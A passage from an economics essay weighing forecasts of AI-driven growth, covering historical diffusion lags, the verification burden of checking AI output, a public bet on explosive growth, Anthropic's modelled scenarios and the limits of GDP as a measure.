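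Measures of physical performance are harder to inflate. Light per unit of energy, work per unit of fuel and grain per acre meant the same in 1750 as they do now. A break in the pace of science should make measures like these improve two or three times faster than before in several unrelated fields, including some that depend on slow experiments. The break could reasonably start in just a few fields, since cotton and iron changed long before most British trades did. But advances in mathematics and software alone, however many, would not be enough.

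Productivity measures progress across the whole economy, but with a delay. If it grew by 3% a year, it would be about 34% higher after ten years, compared with 13% at the usual rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade would raise it by about 250%. Their claim implies a tenfold increase in the rate of growth, much larger than the roughly 2.5-fold increase in English productivity growth after 1750.

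The smaller increase in growth would also take longer to confirm. If productivity growth typically varies by 2 percentage points from year to year, a rise from 1.25% to 3% would take about a decade to distinguish from chance, whereas growth of more than 12% would be clear within a year or two of appearing in the statistics.

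## How long a speed-up takes to reach the economy

The great inventions of the past took decades to show up in productivity statistics. Premise 4, that nothing else would hold growth down for long, therefore partly depends on how many years "long" means. Even if a delay doesn't reduce what a technology eventually adds to output, it spreads the gain over more years, so annual growth is lower.

### Steam, electricity and computers

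Most of the dates below come from The Economist's 2023 column *The AI boom* and Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*.

| Technology | Starting point | Widespread use | Large effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | Passed water power in the 1830s in Britain and the 1860s in America | Peaked after 1850 in Britain |
| Electricity | First commercial power station, 1882 | Passed steam in American horsepower in 1920 | 1920s |
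| Computers | Microprocessor, 1971 | 1980s and 1990s | Mid-1990s to early 2000s |

The date for steam's effect on productivity is Crafts's estimate. American productivity growth slowed between 1888 and 1907, while factories began installing electric power. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

The delay shrank from at least eighty years to about forty and then to about twenty-five. If it keeps shrinking, a boom from AI might come ten to twenty years after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. But three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and the length of each delay depends on the starting date. The delay for steam is about 140 years if counted from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, and the delay for computers is about fifty years if counted from the first electronic machines of the 1940s.

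Part of each delay was also the time the technology itself took to improve. Early steam engines burned so much coal that few businesses could afford to run them. That part could be short for AI if models keep improving quickly.

### Investment, reorganisation and skills

Even a good machine depends on capital and infrastructure. Allen argues that British industry was short of capital for decades. Factories needed power stations and wires before they could use electricity.

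Factories also had to change. A steam engine drove a whole mill through rotating shafts and belts, so machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Many owners at first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts. The economic historian Paul David argued that the big gains from electricity came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then spread over one floor and arrange machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building, and few owners would demolish a good factory to build one.

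A new technology requires knowledge and organisation, which economists call intangible capital. Workers spend time building this capital, but statisticians don't count it as output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that measured productivity growth may therefore fall after a new technology arrives and rise later, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve.

The J-curve could explain a small shortfall in measured growth in the mid-2020s, but it would be a poor explanation for why a boom of 10% a year didn't appear in the statistics. If the share of output going into uncounted investment rises by $\Delta u$ percentage points in a year, measured growth is too low by about $\Delta u$ points. A high but constant share lowers the level of measured output but hardly affects its growth. To hide a gain of one point a year for five years, the share would have to rise by about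 five percentage points, which in the United States would mean an extra $1.5 trillion of uncounted investment a year by the end of the period.

### What could make AI faster

Matthew Boulton and James Watt had to supply a new engine to every customer, whereas a company can run as many copies of a trained AI model as its computers can handle. People can also reach the model through phones, laptops and networks they already have. Partly for these reasons, Americans were using generative AI in 5.7% of their working hours less than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

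AI can also help install itself, which no earlier technology could do to the same extent. It can write the software that connects it to a company's records, convert old files and teach staff how to use it. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested repaired broken computing environments without help, and much of the work of introducing software in a company is of this kind.

Other causes of delay would change less. Data centres need power stations and grid connections. A hospital that wants to reorganise around AI still has to deal with its staff, insurers and regulators. Workers who lose office jobs need time to train for other work. New companies that use AI from the start could take business from old ones, but they would still have to find customers and raise money. AI seems likely to spread much faster than electricity did, but less likely to change the whole economy within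 two or three years.

### Adoption by 2026

In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau's regular business survey. These firms employed 32% of workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures. It is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI developer Anthropic.

A firm counts as an AI user even if it uses AI for one task a week. Clark Center's *AI and Growth* cites a survey in which most companies were still experimenting or running pilots, and only about a third had begun to use AI on a larger scale. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that AI could help with 14% of tasks and that, by mid-2026, people used it in only about a tenth of the cases where it could.

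Their model shows how much this should have raised productivity. To a close approximation, the gain in total factor productivity is

$$\Delta \ln A \approx s_L\,m\,d\,a,$$

where $s_L$ is labour's share of income (0.6), $m$ the share of tasks AI can affect, $d$ the fraction of those cases in which people use it, and $a$ the gain in each case, in logarithms. With $m$ at 0.14, $d$ at 0.10 and $a$ between 0.30 and 0.45, the total gain so far is 0.25–0.4%. Spread over several years, this is far too small to see in national statistics.

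The lack of an AI boom in the productivity data is weak evidence against a later one, but the data don't support a coming boom either. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (October 2026), Messer still saw no boom in the figures and expected none until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building with it.

### Frey's verification tax

The productivity figures also depend heavily on how economists adjust them. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, notes that American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder during good times, shows growth of only 0.2%, though it covers the full year and so isn't directly comparable. Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025 was 2.7%. The gap of 2.5 percentage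 points between his estimate and the San Francisco measure, for roughly the same year, is much wider than any plausible effect of AI so far.

Frey's main argument is that AI differs in kind from earlier tools such as spreadsheets and search engines. Those tools sped up calculation and access to knowledge, and a spreadsheet does not make up its results. AI produces the writing, code or analysis itself, and its mistakes can look right, so someone with expertise must check its output. Frey calls this extra work a "verification tax". In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for made-up citations that opposing lawyers had found in a court filing.

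If AI produces a draft in a fraction $p$ of the time a person would need, and checking takes a fraction $c$, the work speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{p+c}.$$

If checking an AI's draft takes 40% of the time the whole task used to take, an instant draft makes the work only two and a half times as fast. If checking takes longer than the original task, AI slows people down. In studies Frey cites, an AI assistant made customer-support workers about 14% more productive, but AI tools made experienced programmers about 19% slower. Answers to common customer questions are easier to check than changes to a large program.

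The argument explains well why AI helps more with some jobs than others, but it is less convincing as a forecast that AI will raise productivity less than computers did. Output per hour grew about 3% a year during the computer boom, perhaps 1.5 points above its usual rate, and about ten years of that extra growth would raise output per hour by an additional 16%. Frey doesn't estimate how much checking the whole economy would need. Checking can also come to take less work, as it already has for some software because of automated tests. The result for programmers comes from tools of early 2025. Frey's proposals, such as audit trails and rules on who must certify AI's work, would also reduce the burden of checking, though he expects institutions to change more slowly than the models.

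Investors expect more growth. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that spending on AI implies a total of 5 to 58 percentage points of extra American growth by 2030. Jessica Wachter says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of conference call on AI investment* that investment already under way implies annual gains similar to those of the 1990s boom, even if AI improves no further. This method's weakness is that investors can all be wrong at once. The Korea Times expects a crash in AI investment that would reduce retirement savings and slow growth.

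Share prices suggest a large productivity gain in software engineering. Mukherjee, in *The AI productivity boom has begun*, describes a study by Alex Blumenfeld, Jonathon Hazell and two other economists, who compared companies that spend different amounts on programmers. Between November 2022 and December 2025, investors revalued software engineering as if its productivity had permanently risen by 32.6%. If programmers' pay is 1–2% of national output, that gain is worth only 0.3–0.7% of output. The estimate also reflects what investors expect, so much of the gain may not have happened yet.

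### Moll and Imas on growth rates and levels

Moll and Imas's conversion of growth rates into levels also shows how much delay matters. They calculate that becoming ten times as rich in fifteen years takes growth of 16.6% a year. The table puts this beside other gains and periods:

| Total gain | Over 5 years | Over 15 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth richer | 3.7% a year | 1.2% | 0.5% |
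| Twice as rich | 14.9% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Ten times as rich | 58% | 16.6% | 5.9% |

Doubling output is a large change, but if it takes forty years, annual growth is about 1.7%, which looks normal. Two people who forecast 15% and 2% annual growth could therefore agree on what AI will eventually do and disagree only about how long it will take.

Moll and Imas expect growth of 4–5% over the next ten to fifteen years and consider rates above 10% extremely unlikely. They describe the delay with Milton Friedman's phrase about monetary policy, "long and variable lags". Fifteen years of 2% growth raises output by 35%, while fifteen years of 4–5% growth raises it by 80–108%. If AI accounts for the difference, it would leave output roughly a third to a half higher after fifteen years.

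Of their five conditions for double-digit growth, only much faster research depends mainly on what AI can do. Fast automation depends on how quickly companies adopt AI, and two of the others concern demand. The conditions aren't independent. Fast automation would give companies more reason to invest, but it could also reduce their customers' income.

Moll has also bet on his view. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win unless American output per head rises by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Their opponents include William MacAskill, who co-wrote the argument that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade. Imas is not part of the bet.

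The bet's rules measure growth from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and they include only humans in the population. At odds of four to one, Moll has staked $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000, and the total stakes are $240,000 against $60,000.

Someone betting on fast growth breaks even on average if its chance is 20%, so Moll probably puts the chance lower and MacAskill higher, but the bet doesn't show how far apart their estimates are. Someone who expects fast growth might also refuse odds that look fair, because the winnings would be worth less to them if everyone were getting rich quickly. This matters less for MacAskill because his winnings would go to charity. The bet is narrower than Moll and Imas's claim, since growth of 12% a year in the 2030s would prove their forecast wrong, but Moll would still win.

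### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues set out three scenarios for the American economy in 2030 and attach no probabilities to them. The growth rates cover the year up to the start of 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain in each case | 35% | 57% | 123% |
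| GDP above its path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Growth without AI would be 2% a year. The 15.4% is a logarithmic change, equal to ordinary growth of 16.6% a year, which would make a society ten times as rich in fifteen years. That would also be enough for MacAskill's side to win the bet.

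The approximate formula gives productivity gains of 0.7%, 3.2% and 14%, close enough to the model's 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% to show where the differences come from. The gain is twenty times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. The range of tasks contributes a factor of 2.5, the spread of use a factor of 3, and the gain in each case a factor of about 2.7. Capability in the broad sense, meaning the range of tasks and the gain in each case, therefore accounts for about two thirds of the difference on a logarithmic scale, and the spread of use for one third. If AI were as capable as in the extreme scenario but spread as slowly as in the modest one, productivity would rise by about 5% instead of 14%.

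In the model, use spreads along an S-shaped curve. It starts at a tenth of possible cases in mid-2026 and reaches half in about nine and a half years in the modest scenario, a little over four in the substantial one and three in the extreme one. In the United States, electricity took 38 years from the first commercial power station to overtake steam. Software can spread faster, but three years would be extraordinarily fast for work that involves contracts, patients or public money.

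Complementary investment matters almost as much. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how readily the economy adds capital. GDP ends up 21% above its path without AI when the supply of capital responds weakly, and 43% above it when investors supply as much capital as companies want at the usual return.

The 15% growth might also be brief. Suppose people eventually use AI for all cognitive work, but the gain from each use stops at its 2030 level. The formula, together with the model's ratio of output gains to productivity gains, then implies that GDP would reach about twice what it would have been without AI. At the extreme scenario's growth rate, this would take about three years after 2030. Growth could continue if AI kept improving or if robots took over physical work, which the model leaves out.

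In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish technologies in a similar way. The light bulb raised growth only until everyone had one. The electric dynamo led to many further inventions, and the microscope made research itself more productive, so their effects on growth lasted longer. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI acts mostly like the light bulb. Better research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because new ideas accumulate slowly and research still needs physical work. They think this figure is probably too low because they omit some of the feedback between research and automation.

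The extreme scenario also leaves out one of Moll and Imas's main worries, which is that sales and investment could fall if owners of capital neither spend their extra income nor use it to build more machines. In the scenario, GDP is a third higher than it would be without AI, but total labour income is only 0.5% higher, so almost all the extra income goes to these owners. The model has no mechanism for the resulting fall in sales and investment.

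The two sides disagree more about the timing of the effect than about its size. In the extreme scenario, AI adds about a third to output by the start of 2030. Moll and Imas's forecast implies a gain at least that large, but over fifteen years.

### Forecasts and surveys

Most forecasts are far below Anthropic's extreme scenario. *AI's phony war?* (Faster, Please!) reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve expect American growth of under 2% for the next decade. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, contrasts the investment manager ARK Invest, which finds 7% plausible, with the research group Epoch AI, which suggests that growth could exceed 20% under certain conditions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% or more a year, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to expect doublings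 of the economy in the 2030s.

| Forecast | Growth per year | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office, Federal Reserve | under 2% | Next decade |
| Median of five surveyed groups | 2.5% | Substantial AI progress by 2030 |
| Surveyed experts, if AI progress is very fast | 3.5% | By 2050 |
| Elon Musk | 4% | 2027 |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | Next 10–15 years |
| ARK Invest | 7% | — |
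| Amodei | 10–15% | — |
| Epoch AI | over 20% | If certain conditions hold |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | The decade ahead |

The survey results come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), for which Ezra Karger and colleagues questioned academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, people with a strong forecasting record and the general public. The sample included 69 economists and 38 expert forecasters, according to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* The median forecast in every group was 2.5%.

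Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports that respondents expected 3.5% growth by 2050 if AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Actual growth in 2025 was 2.4%. The 3.5% forecast is fairly close to the 2.8% Clancy derived from the size of past fluctuations. In this scenario, respondents also expected labour-force participation to fall to 55%.

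They therefore disagree with Amodei and Aschenbrenner about more than capability. Even when they assume very capable AI, they expect slow adoption or bottlenecks to limit growth. They may also have stayed close to familiar growth rates without working out what such machines could do.

Many people surveyed about AI probably hold views whose consequences for growth they have never worked out, and the same could be true of some experts. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. When the answers of the 3,259 who completed every part are put into a model, they imply median growth of 5.3%. When Karger's team asked the public about growth directly, the median was 2.5%. Some of the gap may arise because the samples differ, or because the model leaves out obstacles that people have in mind.

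The low forecasts differ from one another for other reasons. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that Acemoglu uses the same formula as Aghion and Bunel and disagrees with them only about which numbers to put into it, so better measurements could largely settle their dispute. Moll and Imas disagree with Amodei mostly about how fast AI will spread and whether demand will keep up, and that dispute may take until the 2030s to settle.

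Musk's forecast will be the first to be tested. In September 2026 he guessed that AI would roughly double American growth to 4% the following year, as The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year* reports. Growth of 4% would be strong but not unprecedented, since the economy grew 4.7% in 1999. It could also come mostly from building data centres, which would count as growth even if they turned out to be of little use.

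### What GDP would record

The economist Diane Coyle asks what the added output would be for. American output per head is about $90,000, so a tenfold rise would bring it to about $900,000. Nobody would spend that on ten times as much food and clothing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, seems to accept the point. He says in Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* that growth like the extreme scenario's would require new industries and inventions. Investment in machines and power stations could absorb much of the output for a few years. After that, any forecast of very fast growth assumes that people will find many new things to buy.

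GDP can also overstate AI's immediate contribution and understate its wider benefits. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) points out that GDP includes spending on data centres immediately, before they have made anyone more productive. But companies often treat the cost of training models and preparing data as a running expense, so much of that work does not count as investment.

Trammell's more basic objection, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, is that GDP is a poor way to compare possible futures, and that we should often hope for one in which it grows more slowly. He accepts that people usually live better in countries with high GDP, and as a country's GDP rises. He thinks statisticians could in principle fix familiar omissions, such as free services and housework, but that the deeper problem is that people want different things as they get richer.

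This problem can be large. Official statistics weight the growth of each good by its current share of spending. Suppose that necessities take 80% of spending at first, and that an economy ends up with ten times as much of both necessities and luxuries. If necessities become plentiful first, their growth gets a weight of 80% and measured output rises about eighteenfold. If luxuries become plentiful first, the share of spending on necessities falls to 29%, so their later growth gets only that weight and measured output rises about fivefold, even though people end up with the same goods.

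The forecasts are still meaningful. Spending patterns change little over a few years, and growth of 15% would be obvious on any reasonable measure. The problem is worse for claims about several decades, because two economies with equally advanced technology could have very different measured growth over that time.
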